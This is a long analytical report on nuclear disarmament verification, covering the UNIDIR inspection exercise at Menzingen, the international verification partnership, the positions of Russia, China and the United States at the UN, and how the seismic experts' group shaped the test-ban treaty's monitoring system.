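This protects the design because there should be no warhead in front of the detector. An empty container or a training missile contains no weapon secrets, so an honest host can let inspectors see the full reading and needs no information barrier to protect a warhead design. The host may still want to cover conventional equipment, and the inspectors still have to check that nobody has tampered with the detector. The two sides do not need to agree on a definition of a nuclear weapon, as long as they agree on which tests an object must pass.

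The method also limits the number of places to search. UNIDIR assumes that a responsible government will keep its weapons in secure, specialised buildings, whose locations are largely known. A state could break the agreement by hiding a few weapons in an ordinary warehouse, but it would have to accept poorer security and maintenance. The assumption is reasonable for hundreds of weapons that must be ready for use, but much weaker for a state that wants to hide a handful after everyone else has disarmed.

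Such an agreement would not destroy any warheads, and states could move the weapons back in a crisis. UNIDIR argues that doing so would be deliberate and highly visible, which would reduce the risk that one side misreads the other's intentions. New START involved a similar compromise, since it counted warheads on deployed missiles but did not limit those in storage.

### The inspection at Menzingen

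The Swiss Armed Forces provided a former Bloodhound air-defence missile station near Menzingen, about 600 by 400 metres, with 32 hardened bunkers. Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security and Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory handled the radiation work, and Open Nuclear Network arranged satellite images. The Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland paid for the project. Six people played inspectors, six played hosts and six observed.

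UNIDIR wrote a model inspection protocol for the exercise, taking its overall structure from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and its radiation procedures from New START. The inspectors gave notice at 13:00 on 6 March 2023 and named only Lucerne, their point of entry. They named the site at 8:00 on 8 March, 43 hours later. The host then had one hour to stop any vehicle or container large enough to hold a weapon from leaving.

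A dishonest host could use those 43 hours to start emptying every site that inspectors could reach from Lucerne. UNIDIR responds that removing all of a site's weapons takes several vehicles and a security convoy, which satellites may see. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment* explains that the satellite images were meant to show whether anything left the site after it was named. The images could provide less protection against a host that had kept only one or two weapons there.

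The inspectors spent a little over an hour walking the site in two teams and comparing it with the hosts' diagram. They found several structures missing from the diagram, including a guard station and a shelter labelled "Bierhalle". They also found a bunker that the hosts said was part of the old launch control system. The hosts refused to open it but let the inspectors photograph and measure its doors. The bunker looked identical to those the hosts had declared as possible weapon stores.

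Under the protocol, disputes of this kind go to a joint commission. UNIDIR regards the host's willingness to cooperate as one of the most valuable results of an inspection, because past inspections rarely caught a violation directly. But an honest host may also have secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons. The inspectors at Menzingen could record the refusal, but they could not tell from it whether the host was hiding a violation or protecting unrelated secrets.

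They then examined two declared bunkers, each about 4 by 7 metres. The script had fixed this choice in advance, so the exercise did not test whether a random choice would expose a cheat. The protocol divided objects into four categories:

- **A:** objects that inspectors could check by looking at them or inside them
- **B:** closed containers large enough for a weapon but too small to hold much shielding as well, which inspectors would check with a neutron detector
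- **C:** larger containers that might hide shielding, which called for a method using a radiation source
- **D:** structures resembling the underground vaults that hold American bombs at air bases in Europe

The boundary between B and C matters because New START's neutron test works only if nothing around the object blocks the neutrons. The treaty therefore barred containers during the test. The test also relies on plutonium, so it cannot detect a weapon made only with uranium.

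Some of the simplest checks worked well. At the inspectors' request, the hosts showed that two wooden boxes were empty. The inspectors measured a mock vault covered by a tarpaulin and had a host push the cover inward from both sides to show there was no room for a warhead. One inspector partly lifted a pallet holding a closed plastic container, which suggested that the load weighed less than 100 kilograms. Tapping on the container suggested that it was empty. These checks required little equipment, but a host could prepare for them, for instance by adding weight.

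### The alarm in bunker 201

The organisers set up four other bunkers for radiation measurements, two for neutron tests and two for gamma-ray tests. One of the neutron bunkers held a californium source in a container, and one of the gamma-ray bunkers held depleted uranium projectiles. The remaining containers were empty, and the inspectors did not know which ones they were.

For the neutron test, the team used a helium-3 detector surrounded by polyethylene. They measured the background, then the container, and compared the result with a threshold. To use invented figures, if the background gives 400 counts, random variation will usually change that by about 20, so an alarm set at 480 will seldom go off by chance. A source that adds 200 counts will almost always set it off.

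For the gamma-ray test, Princeton's researchers used a device they had developed. It covered the gap left by the neutron method. However, depleted uranium is probably an easier target than weapon-grade uranium because its strongest gamma rays penetrate shielding better.

The inspection report gives the verdict "Absence confirmed" for the container in bunker 204 and "Anomaly detected" for the one in bunker 201, which failed the neutron test. The inspectors therefore concluded that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons at the site.

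It is unclear whether the alarm was correct. UNIDIR's account of the inspection describes the container in bunker 201 as empty, which would make the alarm false. But the californium was in one of the two neutron bunkers, and "empty" may describe only the item that the container represented. If the container was empty, neutrons from a nearby source may have triggered the alarm.

The background measurement was also poor because the team could not move the containers out of the bunkers and measured the background outdoors instead. Concrete stops some of the neutrons that cosmic rays produce, so the background inside was probably lower. That would make the alarm level too high and increase the risk of missing a real source. Inspectors could avoid this by measuring in an identical bunker that they had checked was empty.

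The exercise also left out checks on whether the detectors were working and authentic, and the players only pretended to seal the chosen items. UNIDIR considered these steps well tested elsewhere and concluded that the experiment demonstrated the "viability" of the approach. The evidence supports this for the searches and visual checks, which took one working day, but is weaker for the radiation tests, since two reported results are too few to show how often the equipment gives a wrong answer.

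### What a large membership adds and costs

Smaller groups reached the field sooner than the partnership. The Quad held LETTERPRESS after two years of preparation, and UNIDIR carried out the Menzingen inspection less than a year after an expert workshop in April 2022. The partnership did not begin practical exercises until Phase II, more than three years after its launch. These intervals understate the smaller groups' preparation, however, because Britain and the United States had been working together for 15 years when the Quad formed, and UNIDIR had published in 2017 the idea of moving weapons to central stores.

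Small groups also found it easier to create realistic conditions. LETTERPRESS and Menzingen took place on military sites, while the first Jülich exercise was held in a research laboratory. The British–American exercise of 2011 went further, using fissile material in a working weapons plant. Each additional country without nuclear weapons makes such access harder to arrange.

The Quad could draw on staff from the weapons establishments. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, took part in LETTERPRESS. No weapons laboratory was among the organisers at Menzingen. The partnership has also had access to weapons laboratory staff, since Sandia's technicians operated equipment at Jülich. According to Plant, the fourteen-step model came largely from a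 British concept, and the United States supplied far more background research than other members. This suggests that a few well-equipped members did much of the partnership's technical work.

Small groups differ in how much they publish. UNIDIR published its protocol, floor plans and inspection report four months after Menzingen, and the University of Hamburg documented the 2022 Jülich exercise in similar detail. The Quad published less, probably because two of its four members had secrets to protect and a possible future treaty to consider.

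The cost of either field experiment is unclear. Plant estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on all its arms control verification research, while its nuclear weapons programme was due to cost more than £40 billion over a decade. He puts the research at less than 0.01 percent of that spending, but his figures give between 0.05 and 0.08 percent. He doubted that the Quad could afford to repeat LETTERPRESS, although its members had wanted a repeatable exercise. The four countries later organised their work into two streams, one on verification strategies and one on technologies, which were to run until 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

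A large membership gives more governments direct experience of verification work. Menzingen had 18 players and LETTERPRESS involved four countries, while the 2019 Jülich exercise alone drew people from 11. Horner and Davenport (2016), in *Verification Partnership Coalesces*, identify expanding the ways states with and without nuclear weapons work together as a key part of the effort. Direct experience matters if a treaty has many members, because a government is more likely to trust an inspection report if its own experts understand how inspectors produced it.

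The smaller groups also used ideas from the partnership. UNIDIR credits it with first considering how the rules for inspecting conventional forces in Europe could apply to nuclear disarmament, and those rules became the framework for the Menzingen protocol.

Plant sees a risk for non-nuclear countries in groups of any size. Nuclear-armed governments can point to joint research as evidence of progress on disarmament without committing to let anyone inspect their weapons. He suggests that Finland, Norway and Sweden use their participation as leverage. For example, they could ask Britain to explain which future agreements its research is for, and to design its new warhead facilities so that inspectors could one day work in them.

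## Russia, China and the United States: who took part, who stayed away, and the United Nations groups

Three of the nine countries with nuclear weapons joined the partnership: the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Russia and China sent observers during Phase I, from 2015 to 2017, but neither took part in Phase II, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have joined, as they are not among the 28 participating countries that Hiroshima for Global Peace names in its review of 2022.

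Russia's absence is a practical problem for the partnership. Any treaty that limited warheads worldwide would have to cover Russia, so the treaty's inspectors would need to work with Russian containers, buildings and safety rules. The partnership's experts have American, British and French colleagues who can warn them if a procedure would be unacceptable at a weapons plant, but they have had no such help from Russia or China since 2017.

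The governments that joined the partnership took on few obligations. Its rules do not require France or the United Kingdom, for example, to let fellow members watch a dismantlement. Both countries have dismantled their retired warheads, but neither has published information about the process. France has been more open about its other facilities. It closed and dismantled its nuclear test sites by 1998, and it reported in 2025 that it was decommissioning the plants that once made its fissile material.

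Neither Russia nor China appears to have explained publicly why it left after Phase I. Both have since given their views, mostly at the United Nations, on preparing verification methods in advance.

### Two groups of governmental experts

No single government leads the work at the United Nations, unlike in the partnership. A group of governmental experts met in 2018 and 2019 to consider how verification could advance nuclear disarmament. The General Assembly then asked for another group, which, according to UNODA, was to have up to 25 participants from all regions and meet in Geneva for four one-week sessions in 2021 and 2022. This group started late and finished its report on 19 May 2023. In the resolution that created it, *Nuclear disarmament verification*, the General Assembly also told the chair to hold two informal meetings in New York where every member state could comment.

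It is unclear whether Russian and Chinese experts served in both groups, but Russia described the later group's arguments in detail, which suggests that it followed them closely.

Both groups reached consensus on their reports. The Vienna Group of Ten, which despite its name has eleven mostly European member countries, welcomed the consensus in a paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting, *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024). It said the 2023 report would provide "a solid conceptual basis" for practical work.

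But experts can agree on a report that simply describes their disagreements. The United Nations' 2023 *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* covers conceptual questions, capacity building (helping more countries acquire verification skills) and the idea of a separate group of scientific and technical experts. By Russia's account, the participants could not agree on whether anyone should develop verification methods before a treaty exists, whether capacity building needed a multilateral effort, or whether to create the technical group. The partnership's whole programme depends on the view that methods should be developed before a treaty exists.

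### Russia's case against preparing in advance

Russia set out its objections in 2025 in *Российский вклад в доклад Генсекретаря ООН 80-й сессии ГА ООН*, a written contribution to a report by the UN Secretary-General. The document does not name the partnership, but it dismisses as purely hypothetical the methods developed in "separate international initiatives", which clearly include the partnership.

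Russia's main argument is that verification rules are part of a bargain in which each side trades concessions on numbers, weapon types and access, and that settling the rules separately and in advance among experts removes an essential element from that bargain. Russia also argues that there can be no universal solution because different agreements need different checks. It cites a 1988 document of the UN Disarmament Commission, which held that the choice of methods depends on the scope and nature of each agreement, and points out that the 2023 expert report reached a similar conclusion.

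This is partly right. The partnership's scenarios show that a treaty capping a country at 500 warheads needs different checks from one that abolishes them. But a seal that reveals tampering, a doorway detector and a method of choosing items at random would be useful in either case. The organisers at Jülich also acknowledged that the partnership does not offer the ready-made template that Russia objects to.

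Russia also argues that designing useful checks requires knowing how a country builds, stores, moves and maintains its weapons, which a nuclear-armed state cannot tell people from countries without nuclear weapons. The experts, it says, must therefore either imitate verification, which it considers worthless, or risk a leak that could help another country build a bomb.

The exercises at Jülich, which used a decoy warhead, come closest to what Russia calls imitation, yet they exposed real faults in the procedures. Other work avoided the choice between imitation and revealing secrets. The teams at Mol measured real plutonium whose composition was public, and the inspectors at Menzingen looked for weapons at a site that was supposed to have none. Russia's objection is stronger for work on an actual warhead, because only people who know the design can judge whether a 500-gram threshold or a particular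 detector would reveal too much.

Russia also took part in the kind of work it now criticises, through the Trilateral Initiative. Mayhew and colleagues write that the initiative lost political momentum before it had settled how to authenticate the equipment or what would count as irreversible. Earlier research might have settled how to authenticate the equipment, but it could not have restored political interest.

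Russia says it prefers to develop verification as part of a binding deal, and the separate Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement would have let it do so. Under that agreement, Russia and the United States each undertook to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues note that the agreement provided for a role for the International Atomic Energy Agency and left the detailed procedures for later. Russia suspended its participation in 2016, and on 27 October 2025 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing from the agreement.

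### China's position

China supports verification in principle. In a paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting in April 2025, summarised by the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, it said that effective verification builds trust between the parties to a disarmament treaty and is an important guarantee that nuclear weapons are completely destroyed. It also said that verification should balance credibility against protecting sensitive information and prevent the spread of weapons knowledge, and that specific measures "should be negotiated and agreed upon by relevant parties".

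That last condition resembles Russia's view, because it leaves the decisions to the states a treaty would bind. But China does not say that preparatory research is useless or harmful. Its position would allow negotiators to choose from methods the partnership had tested, provided nobody presented those methods as already settled.

China's views on transparency may partly explain why it has shown little interest in the partnership. In a November 2025 policy paper, China argued that states should decide for themselves how open to be, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. It called its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first the most practical form of transparency. Inspectors cannot check that pledge by measuring a container. The partnership's methods begin with a state declaring how many warheads it has and where they are, and China does not publish even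 the total.

### The vote on a new expert group

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) by 164 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The governmental experts had been divided over the idea of such a group. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and outline how the group might work. The European Union supported effective verification measures in its reply, the *EU joint reply to UNGA Resolution 79/240* (2025), while Russia called the resolution a mistake.

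Brazil and Norway then proposed creating the group. The General Assembly adopted their text as resolution 80/53 on 1 December 2025 by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) records the same totals for the earlier vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament.

The new group will have 21 members, chosen for their technical knowledge and serving in a personal capacity, so they will not formally speak for their governments. They will meet four times for two weeks each, in Geneva and Vienna, starting no earlier than January 2027 and finishing by September 2029, and will report to the General Assembly. Their programme covers:

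- declarations of nuclear weapons, the removal of deployed warheads and the means of delivering them
- the dismantlement of warheads and storage of their components
- the conversion of nuclear material whose characteristics are secret
- the closure or conversion of weapons facilities, and international monitoring of material and sites
- checks on whether a state that says it has given up its weapons has declared all its nuclear material

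Most of this overlaps with the fourteen steps and the two Ipindovia scenarios. The partnership could supply the group with test results, and the group could share them more widely, including with governments that would not join a body founded by the United States. Eight weeks of meetings leave little time for experiments, so the group will probably depend on work done elsewhere.

Russia and the United States cast the two votes against, and Iran and Israel abstained. About 19 of the UN's 193 members did not cast a recorded vote, but the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace names only North Korea and Syria among them. It seems to name only countries that its review covers, which would mean that the other nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

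| Country | Role in the partnership | Vote on resolution 80/53 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Founder and member | Against |
| United Kingdom | Member | Probably for |
| France | Member | Probably for |
| Russia | Observer in Phase I only | Against |
| China | Observer in Phase I only | Probably for |
| India | None known | Probably for |
| Pakistan | None known | Probably for |
| Israel | None known | Abstained |
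| North Korea | None known | Did not vote |

If China did vote in favour, it was willing to support technical work at the United Nations after staying out of the partnership for eight years. The vote committed it to little, since the experts cannot bind any government. But its support suggests that China accepts some work done before a treaty.

The American delegate explained the vote on 3 November 2025, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate said that the United States shared the goal of better verification, which can stop one side from cheating to gain an advantage, but that it voted no because of the "extensive costs" of the group and the process at a time when UN budgets were under pressure.

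The delegate gave no figure for the cost. The earlier group could have up to 25 people meeting for four weeks in total, or 100 person-weeks, while the new one will have 21 people meeting for eight weeks, or 168 person-weeks, which is still a small programme. The objection fits the Trump administration's wider effort to cut UN activities, which the delegate mentioned at the start of the speech, and is not evidence that Washington opposes verification research as such.

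The United States had probably joined the opposition within a year. Only one country voted against the 2024 resolution, and it was almost certainly Russia, which had strongly criticised it.

No list of the 21 members appears to be public yet. Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they expected the group to begin work in 2027. UNIDIR's expert panel is due to present its policy memos on 10 December 2026, just before the first possible session, so the group's members could use them to plan their work.

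### The United States since January 2025

In 2024 the United States and Switzerland wrote the working paper that looked ahead to a fourth phase of the partnership. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, there has been no known public statement that the United States has withdrawn, but also little public evidence that it is still active.

The partnership held a working meeting in Oslo in June 2025, but the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's account does not list the countries that attended. It is also unclear whether the United States still pays for any of the partnership's work, including the support that NTI provided.

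The part of the State Department most likely to handle the partnership changed the month after the Oslo meeting. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, his statement to a Senate committee on 24 March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, said the department had merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. He said the two had often been at odds and now worked together under one assistant secretary, Christopher Yeaw.

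DiNanno told the senators that arms control agreements must be verifiable and enforceable, and that without both they offer only "the illusion of security". He described the merged bureau's work on export controls, civil nuclear cooperation, visa checks, talks on strategic stability and the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but did not mention the partnership. The omission is weak evidence that the partnership is not a priority, because an official who oversees five bureaus will leave out many small programmes.

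He did promote one new verification project, an AI system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which Trump had called for at the United Nations in September 2025. The convention has been in force for decades without an inspection system. So the administration is willing to back new verification methods, at least where a treaty already exists and the president has taken an interest.

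In January 2026 Trump ordered an end to American support for 66 international organisations, agencies and commissions. *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations as Trump further retreats* (Lee and Amiri, 2026), an Associated Press report, names a dozen of them but not the partnership. Most of the 66 were UN-related bodies working on subjects such as climate, labour and migration, although the list also included the Global Counterterrorism Forum. The State Department said it was still reviewing other organisations.

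The partnership is informal and its conclusions are not binding, so the United States may never formally withdraw and could simply stop sending people. Its absence would still matter, because Americans led much of the technical work and Sandia's staff ran the template system at Jülich. The other members could keep meeting, but they would lose much of their access to people who have worked with real warheads.

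The administration says it would rather negotiate directly with the other nuclear powers. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in the spring of 2026, the American delegation said it had proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that China had no interest because it saw the proposal as a way to shift responsibility for disarmament to other countries. After the conference, Russia's deputy foreign minister said that the conditions for such talks were lacking.

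China and Russia replied that the United States had passed up chances to negotiate a successor to New START. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because of disputes over Iran. The previous two conferences had also ended without one. A week earlier, Trump had told reporters that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping and received a positive response, but he acknowledged that China had made no commitment.

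### Whether research takes the place of disarmament

Egypt voted for the new expert group, but its delegate warned the First Committee that work on verification could distract from disarmament or give nuclear-weapon states another pretext for delay. The delegate said that existing experience, together with the International Atomic Energy Agency, could already meet the need, and that political will was the decisive factor.

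At the same meeting, the US delegate similarly said that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" and blamed China and Russia for refusing serious talks. Russia's written contribution also called for a better international climate instead of hypothetical verification measures. All three governments believe that politics is holding disarmament back, but they disagree about which countries are responsible.

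The wording of some diplomatic texts gives critics reason to worry. The draft final document of the 2022 review conference, quoted by Hiroshima for Global Peace, described support for verification initiatives and capacity building as "an effective step towards the implementation of Article VI", the Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament clause. The conference never adopted the draft. If it had, a nuclear-armed government could have cited its verification research as progress on disarmament while keeping every warhead.

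South Africa complained in 2025 that governments had made little progress on promises from 2000 and 2010 to put surplus fissile material under international verification, and that some nuclear-weapon states had even withdrawn material. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, proposed a standing committee to monitor the disarmament steps that nuclear-weapon states take alone or together. Unlike the partnership, which prepares for future reductions, the committee would examine actual ones.

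Supporters of verification research reply that it should not delay disarmament. The 2025 joint statement in which the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and others treated irreversibility as a matter of degree also said that efforts to understand irreversibility, transparency and verification were "not an end in themselves", and were not a precondition for starting nuclear disarmament or carrying out existing commitments. This answers the charge of delay in principle, and critics could quote it if a signatory used unfinished research as an excuse. The United Kingdom is the only nuclear-armed state known to have signed.

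American records provide a rough test of the critics' claim that research has replaced action. The United States dismantled an average of about 280 warheads a year in the three years before 2015 and about 200 a year from 2015 to 2023. The annual figure rose during Phase I to 354 in 2017, the phase's last year, and had fallen to 69 by 2023. Although the lower average fits the critics' claim, nothing suggests that a small research programme caused either the rise or the fall. The plant that dismantles the warheads also reported beating its 2023 target and hiring more staff.

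Judging by the same records, the United States could answer the criticism by inviting partners to check some of the dismantlement steps that reveal least, such as sealing a container or searching an empty room. About 2,000 retired American warheads were awaiting dismantlement in 2024, and at the 2023 pace the work would take nearly 30 years. The government intends to dismantle them with or without a treaty, so it could make this offer without first negotiating a limit on its arsenal. The offer would show that the research had changed what a nuclear-armed state does. The risk of revealing secrets would remain, and Washington might want something from Russia or China in return.

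Research also preserves skills that governments are losing. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases under New START in April 2020, almost six years before the treaty expired. Mayhew and colleagues warn that future negotiators may be less capable if progress remains stalled. Exercises cannot fully replace experience at a real base, but they let younger officials practise drafting an inspection report or arguing over access. This practice is useful only if someone eventually negotiates, which Egypt and the others doubt.

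The co-chairs of the Prohibition Treaty's working group favoured monitoring fissile material without access to weapons data. If they are right, proving that a secret object is a warhead, which has occupied the partnership since 2014, matters less than it seems. They would also ask a disarming state to make political commitments and build them into how its institutions work.

This would avoid Russia's choice between imitation and leaks, and it would weaken any claim that disarmament must wait for better detectors. It works best for a state that has already decided to give up all its nuclear weapons. A country that kept 500 warheads under a limit would still have fissile material in them, and inspectors could not be sure how much without examining the warheads.

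Mayhew and colleagues note that people often assume the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify disarmament under the Prohibition Treaty, but the treaty's members have not formally decided this. The members hold their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026.

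## The seismic experts' group: research before a treaty that a treaty then used

The partnership has spent almost twelve years preparing to verify a treaty that no government is negotiating. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work in Geneva from 1976 to 1996, when it studied how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear tests. Its designs became the core of the monitoring system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The system is running, although the treaty has still not entered into force.

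### A standing group of seismologists

A nuclear explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris, and one in the ocean sends sound waves a long way. If a country tests deep enough underground, the rock traps the debris, and only seismic waves reveal the explosion from a distance. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by a seismologist who took part in the group for Italy, reports that delegates from both sides of the Cold War agreed on this in Geneva in 1958. The British delegation proposed a network of up to 170 listening posts, which was never built. It would have recognised 90 percent of the earthquakes that were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the other 10 percent, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

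After another one-off meeting of experts in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would produce nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a steady agenda. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body that later became the Conference on Disarmament, created one on 22 July 1976. It asked the experts to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way to send the stations' data, and centres to process it. The experts were to study and report, while the diplomats would negotiate any ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom held their own talks on a ban from 1977 to 1980, without success.

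Romania was the only member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact at the group's first session, in August 1976. Within a year the Soviet Union, Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had also sent experts. India attended from the start, Pakistan soon joined, and a Chinese expert was taking part by July 1986. The members adopted the main text of their reports by consensus, so American and Soviet scientists had to agree on what a test had shown.

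### Three tests, 1984 to 2000

The group proposed that each station send a short summary of every signal it recorded, called Level I data, including the signal's arrival time, strength and main frequency. Data centres could ask for the full recording, called Level II data, when an event looked interesting. A centre can calculate where and when an event happened by comparing arrival times at several stations. An explosion pushes the ground outward while an earthquake slips along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves.

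The first large test ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984 and used only Level I data. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries sent summaries to experimental data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, mostly over the network that weather services use to exchange data. The group reported the results in the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). On average, only 74 percent of the messages reached the centres at the first attempt, and 83 percent after the centres requested the missing ones. Success rates ranged from 96 percent for Europe to 40 percent for Peru.

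The experts thought the main cause of these losses was probably organisational problems, such as wrong message headers and countries announcing their participation too late. They had allowed two weeks to set up reliable communications and concluded that they needed at least six. At most stations, analysts still read paper records by hand and struggled with the number of small local events. One Antarctic station recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus. Some analysts could not always tell a small earthquake from a quarry blast.

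The second test lasted 42 days between April and June 1991 and included full recordings as well as summaries. Conference on Disarmament (1991) reports that 34 countries took part with 60 stations, and that Canberra joined the three earlier data centres. The messages were much cleaner, and fewer than 2 percent contained format errors. But about a fifth of the reported signals arrived late, and the centres left more than half of all reported signals unmatched to any event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many quarry blasts there and covered Africa and South America thinly.

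The four centres also produced different results from the same network's data, and only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four sets of results. After 15 years, the group had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a signal, which a government would need to know before accusing another of a secret test. The 1991 results gave the group a common set of data with which to begin that work.

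For the third test, the group replaced the separate centres with a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia. Full-scale operation began on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary. More than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff. The centre ran until February 2000 and listed 99,212 events in its reviewed bulletins, or more than 50 a day. It started with seismic data and later added instruments that detect underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

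A single centre avoids conflicting official results but removes an independent check. Letting member countries obtain the data and analyse it themselves partly restores that check. The third test is harder to judge than the first two because Console, who was writing about his own group, lists the test's achievements and no faults.

### What the experts supplied and what the negotiators decided

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996. The negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required the negotiators to take the group's work into account. The experts held their last session in August 1996, and the treaty opened for signature on 24 September.

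By then the group had supplied a working design for the seismic network and its data centre, developed procedures that operators had tried and corrected, and trained people to use them. Engineers moved the Arlington software in stages to the new International Data Centre in Vienna, finishing in early 2002. Many of the group's members went on to work for the organisation in Vienna or to represent their governments there.

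The negotiators settled the political questions. They banned every nuclear explosion, however small, even though no seismic network could detect the smallest ones. They planned for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations include 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send data on request. The group's plan for the third test had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. The negotiators also provided for inspections on a suspected state's territory and an executive council of 51 members. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) describes the council's composition. The negotiators left the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear explosion to the member governments.

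The treaty has still not entered into force because its negotiators required all 44 named states to ratify it first, with entry into force 180 days later. The seismic experts had no say in that rule, and better seismology could not have changed it.

The treaty also provides some evidence that long preparation was not essential. Its monitoring system includes networks for underwater sound, low-frequency sound and radioactivity, which had not gone through two decades of joint tests and which Ringdal considered less developed than the seismic network. But they followed the seismic model of stations that send data to a common centre, so the group's work probably made them easier to design.

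### A running system without a treaty in force

Governments did not wait for the 44 ratifications before building the system. In November 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission, which operates the stations provisionally. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of the network at the end of 2025:

| Type of station | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
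| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Underwater sound | 11 | 11 |
| Low-frequency sound in air | 60 | 54 |
| Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| **Total** | **321** | **293** |

Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were also certified, bringing the share of planned facilities that were ready to 91 percent. The networks that had less preparation are about as complete as the seismic one.

The designers of the monitoring system aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world. The threshold is now 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the system, writes in *Less testing was a choice* that it detected every test North Korea has declared, including the smallest. He has an interest in the organisation's reputation, but North Korea announced the tests itself and other countries'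 seismologists also recorded them.

The system is weaker at detecting explosions below 500 tonnes. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its former test site, Lop Nur, in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that neither the treaty's stations nor other civilian seismic networks provided conclusive data. The treaty allows inspectors to be sent in such cases, but only after it enters into force.

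The test ban treaty does not seem close to entering into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists 179 parties and nine states whose ratification is still needed. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

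The organisation has continued to prepare for inspections anyway. In November 2026 it brought about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia for an exercise due to last until 20 November, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). It was the third exercise on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. A rehearsal in Hungary in 2024 involved more than 130 people from 42 countries and an inspection area of 382 square kilometres. At the time, the organisers expected to hold the large exercise in 2025, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024).

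The Namibian exercise resembled the ones at Jülich but was far larger. Its designers invented a suspected test and placed evidence for the inspectors to find, without using nuclear material. Some participants played the inspectors, and others played the inspected state and the governments that had asked for the inspection. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a Russian newspaper interview, Черненко asked Floyd whether Russian experts were taking part, and Floyd replied that of course they were.

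### Why explosions were easier than warheads

Seismologists had three advantages that researchers on warhead verification lack: the rival nuclear powers worked together, seismic signals crossed borders, and measuring them did not reveal weapon designs.

The monitoring system has lasted in good part because rivals took part in it. In 1984 and 1991, Moscow and Washington each ran a data centre, so neither side had to accept the other's analysis on trust. Russia now hosts 32 of the 337 facilities. It completed its last one in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty, and still sends the data to Vienna. The warhead partnership has had no such involvement from Russia or China since Phase I.

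But joint research did not persuade governments to ratify. Of the nine missing states, seven took part in the group's sessions or tests: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Egypt and Iran. India had an expert at the first session but has never signed. The timing also suggests that politics mattered more than technical readiness. The experts had produced a detailed design and completed a large test by 1986, yet multilateral negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War.

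Because seismic waves cross borders, scientists could do the research without anyone's permission. The United States paid for a large array of seismic instruments in Norway, partly to learn what outsiders could detect. PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute, reports that when scientists later compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records, they found that it had registered every test. Neighbours can record these waves even if a state stays out of the monitoring system, but no one can measure a state's warheads if it keeps inspectors away from them.

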